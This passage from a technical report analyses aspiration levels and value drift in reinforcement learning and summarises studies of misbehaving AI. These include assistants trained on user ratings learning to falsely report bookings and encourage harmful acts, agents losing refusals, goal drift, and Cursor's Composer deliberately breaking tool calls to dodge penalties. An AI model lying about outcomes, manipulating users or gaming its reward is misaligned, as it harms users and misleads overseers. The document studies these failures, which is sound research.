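| Empty square after one visit | −0.095 | 94.905 |
| Food square after one visit | 0.005 | 95.005 |
| Food square in the long run | 5 | 100 |

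The gap between the columns is always 95. To see why, take an agent that learns only from the Compare term, with weight w. Its update is

new Q = Q + α × (w × (r − ρ) + γ × best next Q − Q)

Now define a second set of estimates, U = Q/w + ρ/(1 − γ). Substituting U for Q gives

new U = U + α × (r + γ × best next U − U)

This is ordinary Q-learning on the unmodified payoff. The aspiration affects only the starting point, because U is ρ/(1 − γ) when Q is zero. Q and U always rank the actions in the same order, so the two agents would always choose the same actions if they had the same random outcomes. The derivation requires a task with no terminal state. These gridworlds meet that requirement because the agent's updates never take the end of its life into account.

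If the reward also includes the Objective term, the equivalent starting value shrinks from ρ/(1 − γ) to w₃/(w₁ + w₃) times that amount. In the simplest world, the best Compare-only agent had an aspiration of 0.9, equivalent to starting at 90. The best agent that mixed Objective and Compare was equivalent to starting at 45, and it earned 2,095, almost exactly as much as the Compare-only agent.

For a fixed aspiration in these worlds, comparison can be reduced to optimistic starting values. Dubey and colleagues report that a test in their supplement found that comparison can't be reduced this way, but a test might find a difference if its optimistic agents started at a value other than ρ/(1 − γ), for example at 1 instead of 90.

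The equivalence also weakens a conclusion they draw about happiness. They treat the subjective reward as the agent's happiness and suggest a trade-off between happiness and success, because the most successful agents tend to be moderately unhappy. But the two agents in the table make the same moves, although one receives 0.05 per step at the food and the other receives 1, so the unhappiness isn't necessary for the success. The simulations do show that comparison helps a learner that starts with estimates of zero and otherwise explores only by moving at random.

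Sun and colleagues subtracted a constant from every reward to encourage exploration, and also tested adding one. Adding a constant is like starting with low estimates, so the agent avoids actions it hasn't tried. This is useful when an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't check whether an untried action is good. Adding a constant improved two standard methods for such problems, and subtracting one made them worse.

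According to their analysis, a novelty bonus can also discourage exploration if it starts near 1 everywhere, because it then acts as a positive shift. The agent also receives the bonus only after visiting a new place, whereas a high starting estimate attracts it beforehand. In navigation tasks, Sun and colleagues subtracted a constant so that the bonus was never positive, and the agents explored much better.

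### When the food moves

High starting estimates also explain most of the benefit when the food moves. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and an ordinary agent has learned that the food square is worth 100. Once the food is gone, each step on that square lowers the estimate by 0.1%. If the agent's estimates started at 95, it leaves after about 51 steps, because the empty square now looks worse than squares it has never tried. If its estimates started at zero, it still values the empty square at 50 after about 690 steps. The Expect term speeds up the switch further by lowering the effective discount factor, so that the food square is never worth much more than 1.

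This optimism runs out because every search lowers the agent's estimates of the squares it crosses, and a fixed aspiration never raises them again. The food moved only three times in the simulation, so the results don't show whether a fixed aspiration would still help after thirty moves.

### Aspirations that are too high

In the 7 by 7 world where reaching food sends the agent elsewhere, the best aspiration was 0.05, close to the 0.06 per step that the agent earned. Much higher or lower aspirations reduced its payoff. With an aspiration of −0.1, every empty square counts as a success, so the agent has no incentive to look for food.

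An aspiration of 0.5 is equivalent to starting every estimate at 50, several times what any square is worth there. The agent has 12,500 steps to correct its estimates for about 245 combinations of square and action, or about 51 updates for each. With a step size of 0.5, those updates would lower an unrewarded estimate only to about 39, so the agent would spend its whole life exploring.

Dubey and colleagues also simplified the larger grid by removing the poison and sinkholes and always sending the agent back to its starting area after it ate. One Compare-only agent there learned to take three steps to reach food in the next square. They suggest that it had developed an aversion to returning, because each return lowered its estimates for the starting area until it avoided eating so that it wouldn't have to go back.

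But the aspiration in this world was only 0.001, equivalent to starting an ordinary agent's estimates at 0.1. Because no rewards are negative, those estimates can't fall below zero, so the comparing agent's estimate of the start can't fall below −0.1. Food gives a reward of 1, so this penalty is too small to make food unattractive.

Small errors in the estimates could produce the same detour. At γ = 0.99, two extra steps reduce the value of the food by only 2%, which a noisy learner could easily miss. The best Expect + Compare agent in the original large grid had an effective discount factor of about 0.62, at which the same two steps reduce the value by more than 60%. This larger difference could be why the Expect term helped, though Dubey and colleagues didn't test this.

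The paper reports that lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through the agent's life also removed the aversion, and worked better than adding Expect. The evidence is weak. The paper gives the same result for both agents (average 145.15, standard deviation 11.13), so at least one of the figures may be a misprint. Lowering an aspiration of 0.001 by 10% also changes each reward by only 0.0001 and long-run estimates by at most 0.01.

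### Aspirations that keep rising

Dubey and colleagues studied moving aspirations more thoroughly in bandit tasks with ten options. Usually the best option had an average payoff of 1, and the others averaged between −1 and 0.9. In one task the others all averaged between 0.87 and 0.97. In another the options swapped payoffs halfway through, and in the last the payoffs drifted throughout. The table shows the average total payoff over 5,000 choices.

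| Task | No aspiration | Fixed aspiration | Changing aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options well apart | 4,384 | 4,649 | 4,796 |
| Options nearly the same | 4,792 | 4,786 | 4,791 |
| Payoffs swap halfway | 4,191 | 4,561 | 4,559 |
| Payoffs drift constantly | 32,220 | 30,880 | 34,609 |

In the first task, the agent without an aspiration chose at random one time in ten, and the comparing agents never did. Random choices alone reduced its reward by about 470 over 5,000 steps, more than the 265 by which the agent with a fixed aspiration beat it. An agent with a high aspiration can explore without random choices, because each option it tries falls short of the aspiration and it moves on to the next. A standard method that gives rarely tried options a bonus did better still, at 4,876.

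When the options were nearly the same, comparison brought no benefit, but the agent with the fixed aspiration still scored every result 3.5 lower. Dubey and colleagues liken this to the "paradox of choice", in which people with many similar options become less satisfied without choosing better.

In the drifting task, unlike in the others, an aspiration does something that a starting estimate can't. The best strategy began with an aspiration of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 after every choice. If the agent last tried an option 200 choices ago, it judged that option against an aspiration 1 lower than the current one, so it now overrates the option by 1. A steadily rising aspiration therefore works like a bonus that grows with the time since the agent last tried an option, which is useful when old information goes out of date.

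By the end, the aspiration had reached 26.5, while the average payoff was about 7. The agent was more dissatisfied than ever but still earned more than the others. Its goal hadn't changed, because the rising aspiration affected only how often it checked its alternatives.

### Users who get used to good answers

The reference point can also belong to the person who supplies the reward. Suppose a user is used to answers of quality 5 and rates each new answer by how far it exceeds that standard. After each answer, her standard moves a tenth of the way towards that answer's quality. A short answer of quality 6 scores 1. If the assistant then switches to thorough answers of quality 8, the first scores 2.9, the sixth 1.7 and the twelfth 0.9, although they are all equally good.

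If the assistant remembers only the latest rating for each style, it goes back to short answers, because the last short answer earned 1 and the last thorough one earned 0.9. The next short answer earns −1.2, so the assistant returns to thorough ones. It made the mistake because it compared ratings the user had given by different standards. A developer who watched the average rating could make a similar mistake and conclude that the assistant was getting worse.

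Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, simulated recommender system users whose preferences change as they consume content. They cite experiments in which people's enjoyment ratings for a song dropped by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in, and ratings for paintings dropped by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings.

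In one model of hedonic adaptation, a user's preferences drift back to a fixed baseline whatever the system recommends. Suppose a user rates a song 6, her baseline rating is 2, and her rating moves a tenth of the remaining distance to the baseline at each step. It falls to 5.6, then to about 5.2, and eventually approaches 2. It falls just as fast if she listens to something else.

Another model from Curmei and colleagues, which they call operant conditioning, has a moving reference point, the average of the user's past ratings. Her preferences move towards content that is better than this average and away from content that is worse. If the system always recommends what it expects her to like most, her interest rises and falls in cycles. Pleasant surprises strengthen her preference for one kind of item and raise her expectations, until a slightly disappointing item starts a decline that ends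 in boredom. Later her expectations fall far enough for something new to surprise her. These cycles are a prediction of the model. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for them and did not fit their models to real users.

They also simulated users who come to like whatever they see often. For users with fixed preferences, a standard rule that picks items at random, but favours those the user likes more, gives the best possible trade-off between engagement and variety. For users who grow to like what they see, another rule did better on both measures, so a company that tracked only those would count it as an improvement. This rule recommended only items in the direction the user's estimated preferences had just moved, which kept pushing her preferences further that way.

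### When it pays to change the user

A system that plans ahead might learn to change users because the changed users give higher ratings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) by letting the reward function depend on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later exposure +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each exposure breaks even after two exposures and gains after three, so it converts him if its horizon covers three or more. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person who can change once and never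 change back. If the best average rating after the change is higher than the best without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change.

A short horizon doesn't always help. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system will choose it unless the system looks more than one step ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement the system should serve, and find a problem with each.

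| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to change the person |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The person can't change their mind |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them develop better, and may still influence them |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often the system may do nothing |
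| The person now, with no thought for later | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible version, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | Often the system may do nothing |

Standard training of language models on human ratings resembles the second row, because people rate an answer after reading it. If flattery raises their ratings, training rewards flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the third row with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimized for his original wish would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

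A user with a moving reference point can create similar trouble even if her view of what is best never changes. Suppose she gives a thumbs-up only when an answer is better than the previous one. She is used to quality 5, and the assistant can reach 8. Three answers of quality 8 get one thumbs-up, but answers of 6, 7 and 8 get three. An assistant that plans three answers ahead will therefore give worse answers first, although three 8s would do at least as well by any fixed standard. If she rated the size of the improvement instead, both sequences would total 3, so the assistant would have no reason to start well. If she also approved of answers that matched the previous one, the assistant would gain nothing by starting with worse answers.

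These examples are tiny, and their makers chose the numbers. Carroll and colleagues argue that such examples are enough for their purpose, since a single counterexample refutes the idea that an objective is always safe. But we can't infer from them how often real systems would have the problem. That depends on how easily people change, how far ahead the system plans, and whether it learns the strategy in training.

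Retraining on fresh feedback may not solve the problem. Suppose Bob picks up conspiracy theories from a friend, and the developer then retrains the system on his new ratings. The system used to keep such content away from him but now supplies it, which keeps his ratings the same for the next round of training. If Bob lost interest on his own before that round, the system would act to revive his interest, because it would still be using the ratings from the last retraining. Its learning rule would be unchanged, but this would be value drift, because the system would be promoting the content against Bob's current wishes.

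## Experiments on language models that go on learning

Bob exists only in a calculation, but researchers have also experimented on real language models. They have trained models on ratings from simulated users, had models train themselves, and given agents a memory that grows as they work. Many of these models became more willing to do harm. That alone doesn't show value drift, because a model that starts to answer dangerous requests may have forgotten how to refuse, or may have gained an ability it used to lack.

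It also matters whether an experiment changed the model's weights, its stored memory or only the text of the current task.

### Models that train themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise while an agent improves itself. They tested four models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems, tries to solve them, and learns from whether its solutions work. The table gives percentages before and after this training.

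| Starting model | Safe answers to 400 harmful requests | Refusals of 160 requests for malicious code | Score on a mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | not tested | 64.8 → 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | not tested | 66.2 → 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 31.3 → 0.6 | 54.0 → 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 32.5 → 5.0 | 54.8 → 78.6 |

The smaller coding model went from 50 refusals to 1. Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on the two 7B models and tested them every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually throughout, so no single update caused the decline.

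The models got better at mathematics, so they had not lost skill overall. Some of the decline may come from greater skill. The first two models in the table are base models, which have usually had little training in how to refuse, and their answers may have counted as "safe" only because they were too poor to help anyone. The loss of outright refusals in the coding models is harder to explain this way.

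Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems and solutions that the models had written for themselves. They then fine-tuned the original 7B coding model to imitate the correct solutions, without any reward. Its share of safe answers fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. They suggest that the pressure to optimise for the task is the main cause of the decline in safety, but forgetting fits the result at least as well. In *RL's Razor*, imitation moved models further from their starting point than reinforcement learning did and made them forget more. Shao and colleagues did not report how far their models had moved, so forgetting remains a guess.

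To restore safety, the researchers trained the evolved 7B base model on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. This raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% at the start. The remaining gap is five answers out of 400, too small to show that the model was still less safe than at the start.

A second self-training system, SEAgent, operates a computer by clicking and typing. After training, it completed 55.3% of a set of harmful or risky tasks, up from 39.5%. But its success at ordinary word-processing tasks also rose, from 4.4% to 31.8%, so it may have completed more harmful tasks only because it had become better at using a computer. Shao and colleagues therefore measured how often the agent tried to do the harmful task, and found that this also increased in most categories. The trained agent carried out requests of a kind that the original had refused, such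 as putting a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten viewers.

Absolute-Zero has a moving standard. The model earns a reward for inventing problems it can learn from, and the reward for a problem presumably falls once the model can solve it easily. Nobody compared this with a fixed standard of difficulty. But safety declined more in the imitation run, which had no reward, so a moving standard can't be necessary for the decline.

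### How training changes a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use "value drift" more broadly than this report does, for any shift in the opinions a model expresses during training. They asked models 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as support, neutral or oppose.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' opinions early, and sometimes by a lot. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised support by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, but the models mostly picked up the stances in the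 data. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

Developers usually follow this stage with training on preferences, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that, with popular datasets, this second stage changes the model's opinions very little, but some of the changes they report are larger than that suggests. Support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 points with another method, SimPO, which is more than Alpaca's effect on views on immigration.

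They suspected that the better and worse answers in these datasets rarely disagreed about values, so they wrote a dataset of 9,453 prompts in which one answer always took the supporting side and the other the opposing side. When they marked the supporting answers as better, support on immigration changed by the following amounts:

| Method | Reference model | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | fixed, with a KL penalty | 0 points |
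| SimPO | none | +15 points |
| DPO | fixed, built into the learning rule | +53 points |

PPO's result probably comes from its KL penalty, since the model moved more when Bhatia and colleagues weakened the penalty. But DPO (direct preference optimization), which also compares the model with a frozen copy, moved the model's opinions furthest. So whether a method uses a fixed reference is a poor guide to how far the model will move, at least when the methods differ in so many other ways. None of the runs tested a moving reference.

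After fine-tuning, the models did as well as before on tests of general ability, so lost skill is an unlikely explanation. The design's weakness is that it measures only what models say. A model that turns neutral on immigration may have learned to avoid controversial topics, and its stated opinions may not carry over to how it acts as an agent. Bhatia and colleagues do cite a 2026 blog post by Josh Engels and others, who found that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models.

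### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, added simulated users who rated the model as it learned, which both of those studies lacked. In each round, Llama 3 8B talked with users played by another language model, which gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings with KTO and used the new model in the next round.

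Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the assistant learned to leave out the risks. This is close to Bob's case, since the assistant got higher ratings by changing the state of the person who rated it.

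In the most informative test, users who wanted to do something harmful discussed it with a chatbot therapist. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and the descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on it. The model learned to encourage them but kept giving the other 98% proper advice, so forgetting can't easily explain the change. This is the strongest evidence for value drift among these experiments, because the model's behaviour came to promote approval in exactly the cases where approval and the user's welfare diverged.

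When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Training may therefore have changed its beliefs about what helps people more than its goal. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chooses, so this evidence is inconclusive.

Neither remedy worked reliably. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even though the model scored better on safety tests. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

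KTO's reference point was probably not the cause. Preliminary runs with a variant of expert iteration, which trains a model to imitate its own best-rated answers and has no reference point, gave similar results. The users' standards didn't change either, because each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, too short for anyone to get used to good answers.

These were small models from 2024, and no real person rated them. Later work suggests that the source of the ratings can influence a model in less obvious ways. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used judges with different traits, such as a preference for sloths or for lemurs, to score strings of numbers or syllables. The trained model tended to shift towards its judge's trait, even though the text it was rewarded for was unrelated to animals.

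### Memories that make an agent act

In other experiments, the weights stayed fixed and only the agent's memory changed. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of practice on 50 ordinary software problems, after which it stored strategies that had worked. They then asked it to write malicious software. It refused 87 of 160 requests (54.4%), compared with 159 (99.4%) without the memory. It successfully produced malicious code for 33 requests, up from 1, and in the other 40 it neither refused nor succeeded.

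The two prompts differed in more than the memory. The first only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. The second also included an instruction to learn from successful tasks and use their strategies to complete the current one. Some of the drop in refusals may come from that instruction, or just from the prompt being much longer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents stored experience from harmless web tasks and then faced harmful ones. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the stored experience with an equal length of extra system instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks the agents carried out.

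| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories matters, while length has little effect. The memories described how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop. Retrieving more of them at a time made the agents less safe, and they did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

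Zhao and colleagues also read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In simulated household tasks, between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, happened mainly because the memory helped the agent format its commands correctly. The agent had previously failed for technical reasons and now succeeded. Anyone who simply counted unsafe actions would mistake these gains in skill for a loss of caution.

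When the stored experience included refusals, the agents carried out fewer harmful tasks but also refused more harmless ones. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below 99.4%, and the agent solved just as many ordinary software problems.

### Repeating whatever earned a good rating

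In another test, Shao and colleagues gave a medical agent a memory containing customer ratings. Reassuring people and suggesting lifestyle changes had earned a good rating 99% of the time, while sending them to an emergency room had earned one only 1% of the time. Some users had complained about expensive trips to hospital for trapped gas or a panic attack. When a new user wrote that he had been shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro told him to rest, breathe deeply and drink enough water.

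A customer service agent had records in which refunds nearly always pleased customers and explanations of company policy rarely did. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, the agent refunded her latest order.

In one typical run of 40 such cases, in medicine, finance, sales and customer service, seven models made an inappropriate choice about two thirds of the time. GPT-5 did so in 14 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. Without the memories, no model made an inappropriate choice in any case. Telling the models to treat memories only as reference reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

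Shao and colleagues wrote those memories by hand, but they also let a service agent build up its own memories over 100 simulated conversations and tested it after every ten. It behaved well until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was granting refunds freely. One good rating among fifty would barely change a running average, but an agent that retrieves individual past cases can give a single case a lot of weight.

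The prompt in the hand-written cases defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100. This aspiration level was the same with and without memories, so the memories mainly changed the agents' estimate of how to reach it. This looks more like the coffee robot avoiding a corridor than like value drift. Models differed in how much the target affected their choices. With the same kind of memory, Claude Sonnet 4 sent the gunshot victim to the emergency room and wrote that his safety mattered more than the rating.

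### Drift within a single task

Some agents depart from their instructions during a single long task, even with fixed weights and no stored memory. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using a simulated fund manager. In some runs it was instructed to maximise profit while messages and news reports urged it to invest in low-emission companies, and in others these goals were swapped. Every model they tested drifted to some extent, particularly over long tasks and under pressure. This seemed to be partly because models increasingly copy patterns already in the text as it gets longer.

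The agent may read about its profits, but no learning rule uses them to change its weights or a stored policy, so it isn't learning from reward. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can drift without such learning. Most newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps despite the pressure. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although they had never received anything for the earlier trades. GPT-5.1 went back to the assigned goal.

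In another test, models pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote their instructions to ask for low emissions. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but Claude usually followed the new goal when its reasoning mode was on. As in the slot-machine experiments, the model was capable of the right behaviour, and changing how it worked through the problem could restore it.

The drift score also reflects mistakes that have nothing to do with goals. It works out to the share of the fund invested against the goal plus half the share left uninvested, so a manager who forgot to invest anything would score 0.5. Some models recognised the new goal and bought the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. GPT-5 mini improved greatly when the instructions stated that its budget included the stocks it already held, so it had apparently misunderstood the task.

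In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) separated preferences from mistakes better by running each conflict in both directions. An agent had to follow a rule through 12 programming requests while comments in the code argued against it. In one version the rule favoured speed over security and the comments favoured security. In the other, the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. An agent that was merely losing track of its instructions should break both rules about equally often. GPT-5 mini broke the speed rule in none of the ten runs at first and in all of them by the ninth request, but it rarely broke the security rule.

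The model already favoured security before the task began, so its values may have been the most stable part of the experiment. It drifted from its instructions towards what it had learned in training. Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse in one test, exporting personal data without anonymising it after reading comments that anonymisation would reduce accuracy. Some of the rule-breaking that occurred without any pressure looked accidental, because a second check for deliberate violations did not detect it.

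Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tries to divide drift into losing a goal and losing track of the objects the goal concerns. Removing an agent's external store of plans raised its rate of abandoning the plan from 0 to 100%. But in the runs without the store, the software worked out a plan for scoring and never showed it to the agent, so the agent could hardly have followed it. The rate also comes from only two usable runs, and no agent completed a level of any game.

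### The missing experiment

None of the experiments on memory or context changed only a reference point, and the experiments on weights compared whole training methods. A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same tasks. A frozen grader would give every answer a hidden quality score from 0 to 10, and only the rule for converting that score into a reward would differ between copies.

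A simulated user approves the first copy's answers if they score at least 5.5, half a point above a fixed reference of 5. The second copy's answers have to score at least half a point above the running average of past answers. Suppose the model can write a plain solution that always scores 7, or an ambitious one that scores 10 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 6. The first copy earns approval for every plain solution and half of the ambitious ones, so it learns to write plain ones.

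The second copy also starts by preferring plain solutions, but these solutions push the average towards 7. Once the average passes 6.5, a plain solution no longer earns approval, while an ambitious one still does half the time. The copy then switches to ambitious solutions until the average falls below 6.5 again. Over a long run, it uses each kind about half the time, which lowers quality by an average of half a point per answer.

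Two more copies would learn from the quality score itself, one with 5 as the baseline in the learning rule and the other with the running average. The earlier proof implies that both will come to prefer plain solutions, apart from the effects of noise. If they didn't, something other than the objective would be influencing what they learn.

The transfer test comes after training, with the weights frozen and no more ratings. The researchers give each copy new kinds of task, tell it the true average quality of each option, and instruct it to choose the option with the highest average. If the second copy now picks the plain solutions, it had only learned what its old user approved of. If it keeps gambling despite being told the averages, that would be evidence of value drift. The researchers should also ask each copy directly for a plain solution, to check that it can still write one, and give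 it some dangerous requests, to check that it still refuses them.

Habit could produce the same result. *Connect the Dots* (2026) proves, for a simple task with two actions, that a model trained by policy gradient learns to take the situation into account if the training tasks are balanced. If one action is best too often, the model comes to favour it in every situation. To avoid this, the ambitious solution would have to be better in about half of the training tasks.

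Keeping the scores the same for every copy is also difficult, because each copy writes its own answers and these soon differ. The researchers could train every copy on one recorded set of answers, but then a baseline is guaranteed to cancel out only if the learning rule corrects for the copies not having written those answers themselves. It would be best to run the experiment both with recorded answers and with each copy's own.

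Existing studies cover parts of this design. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandit tasks with one type of random payoff and tested them on another. The models did fairly well, though those that learned from the payoffs alone transferred less reliably than those that learned from a standard algorithm's choices. The study updated the models' weights and tested transfer, but it had no moving reference. *Humanline* moved the reference model at different intervals but measured only answer quality.

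*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* seems to offer the nearest published comparison. In one set of runs, a reward based on a fixed reference replaced the usual one. The judge's trait still passed to the model in all eight pairs of runs, but the effect was about half as large (0.043 against 0.089). With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The model trained with the fixed reference had also moved only about a sixth as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, so a smaller effect would be expected. A test of moving reference points would need to compare copies that have moved equally far, as well as copies trained for equally long.

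## Deployed systems updated from user feedback

Several companies have described what happened when they trained a product on its users' reactions. Most of these accounts are blog posts that give few margins of error and only partly describe the reward. They are still the best evidence of which problems appear in practice, though tests that change only the reference point may not exist yet. In each case, the company may have rewarded the wrong thing or judged the right thing by a standard that moved.

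### When to show nothing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then

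expected reward for showing = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore gives a higher average reward than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. The average reward for showing one is 0.15 when p is 40% and -0.15 when p is 10%.

The 25% is a reference point, but the designer picks it and it stays put. The same reward would result from paying 1 for every acceptance and charging 0.25 for every suggestion shown. The charge affects behaviour because silence avoids it. If the learning rule subtracted 0.25 from every outcome, including silence, the subtraction would be a baseline and would cancel, and the model would learn to show anything that had any chance of acceptance. (Cursor's real reward also considers the size of a suggestion and jumps to other places in the code.)

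Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. Policy-gradient methods need data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version, collects users' responses and updates it again, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the improvement was mostly that they saw fewer unwanted ones. Assuming the old acceptance rate was 30%, users went from rejecting 70 suggestions for every 30 they accepted to rejecting about 49.

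Cursor may not have needed rapid updates to get its result. GitHub trains a similar model for its Copilot assistant, using another model to grade the suggestions. It releases a new version only after offline tests, use by its own engineers and an A/B test that sends some live traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one. Its November 2025 release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, nearly the same as Cursor's result.

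Tab's threshold is fixed, but its users' standards could still change. Suppose people get used to good suggestions and now accept only 20% of a kind they used to accept 30% of the time. The expected reward falls from +0.05 to −0.05, so the model stops showing that kind. Only the users have changed, not the model's objective. But if the model never shows such suggestions again, it gets no data on whether users would accept them later.

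The reward also depends on how a company records rejections. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer reads a long suggestion for twelve seconds and likes it, the model is still trained not to make it. This flaw in the reward would exist even if nobody's standards ever changed.

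### Two ways to avoid a bad mark

Cursor's Composer model handles longer jobs by reading files, running commands and editing code. For each update, Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and turn users' reactions into rewards. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report no margins of error. The first two figures might also improve if the model avoided difficult edits, and Composer learned two ways to do so.

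The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor's training program originally discarded any example with a broken call, and Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. If, for example, success earned +1 and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success would be worth −0.4 on average, while a broken call would carry no penalty. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. They don't explain how they noticed the problem.

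In the second, Composer learned to ask for clarification instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the quality of its edits, and a reply with only a question contains no edit to penalise. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the share of replies with edits was falling, and Jackson and colleagues expected it to fall steeply if they did nothing. They caught this by monitoring the editing rate, and they changed the reward function to stabilise it.

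In both cases, a reward of zero was better than an expected loss. The same was true for the robot that switched itself off to avoid comparison with its old rewards. Tab stays silent for the same reason, but in its case the designers intended this.

A fixed but badly specified reward is enough to explain both failures. A moving baseline could have made the first one much worse, though, because discarding an example leaves the weights unchanged, just as a reward equal to the baseline would, so the example is treated as an average performance.

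Suppose Composer faces four equally common kinds of task, with success rates of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% and average rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.4. With a baseline fixed at 0, the model gains by breaking the call only on the hardest kind. If the baseline is instead the average reward of the examples the program keeps, it starts at 0.2, so the model gains by breaking the call on the two hardest kinds. Once it does, the average of the remaining examples rises to 0.6, so it also gains by breaking the call on the 70% tasks and ends up attempting only the easiest kind.

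The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the rule subtracts the baseline after every action, and here the rule doesn't subtract it after broken calls. Cursor's fix removes the incentive, as would a separate baseline for each kind of task. Jackson and colleagues don't report which baseline they used, so there is no evidence that this spiral happened.

They write that the incentive to ask questions "never reverses" because of a quirk in the reward. A reward that deducted marks for bad edits but gave none for good ones would have this effect. So would a reward that compared each edit with the average of recent edits, since that average would rise as the riskier edits disappeared. The first explanation is simpler. A developer could test the second by freezing the average and checking whether the editing rate still fell.

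### Hearts and goodbyes

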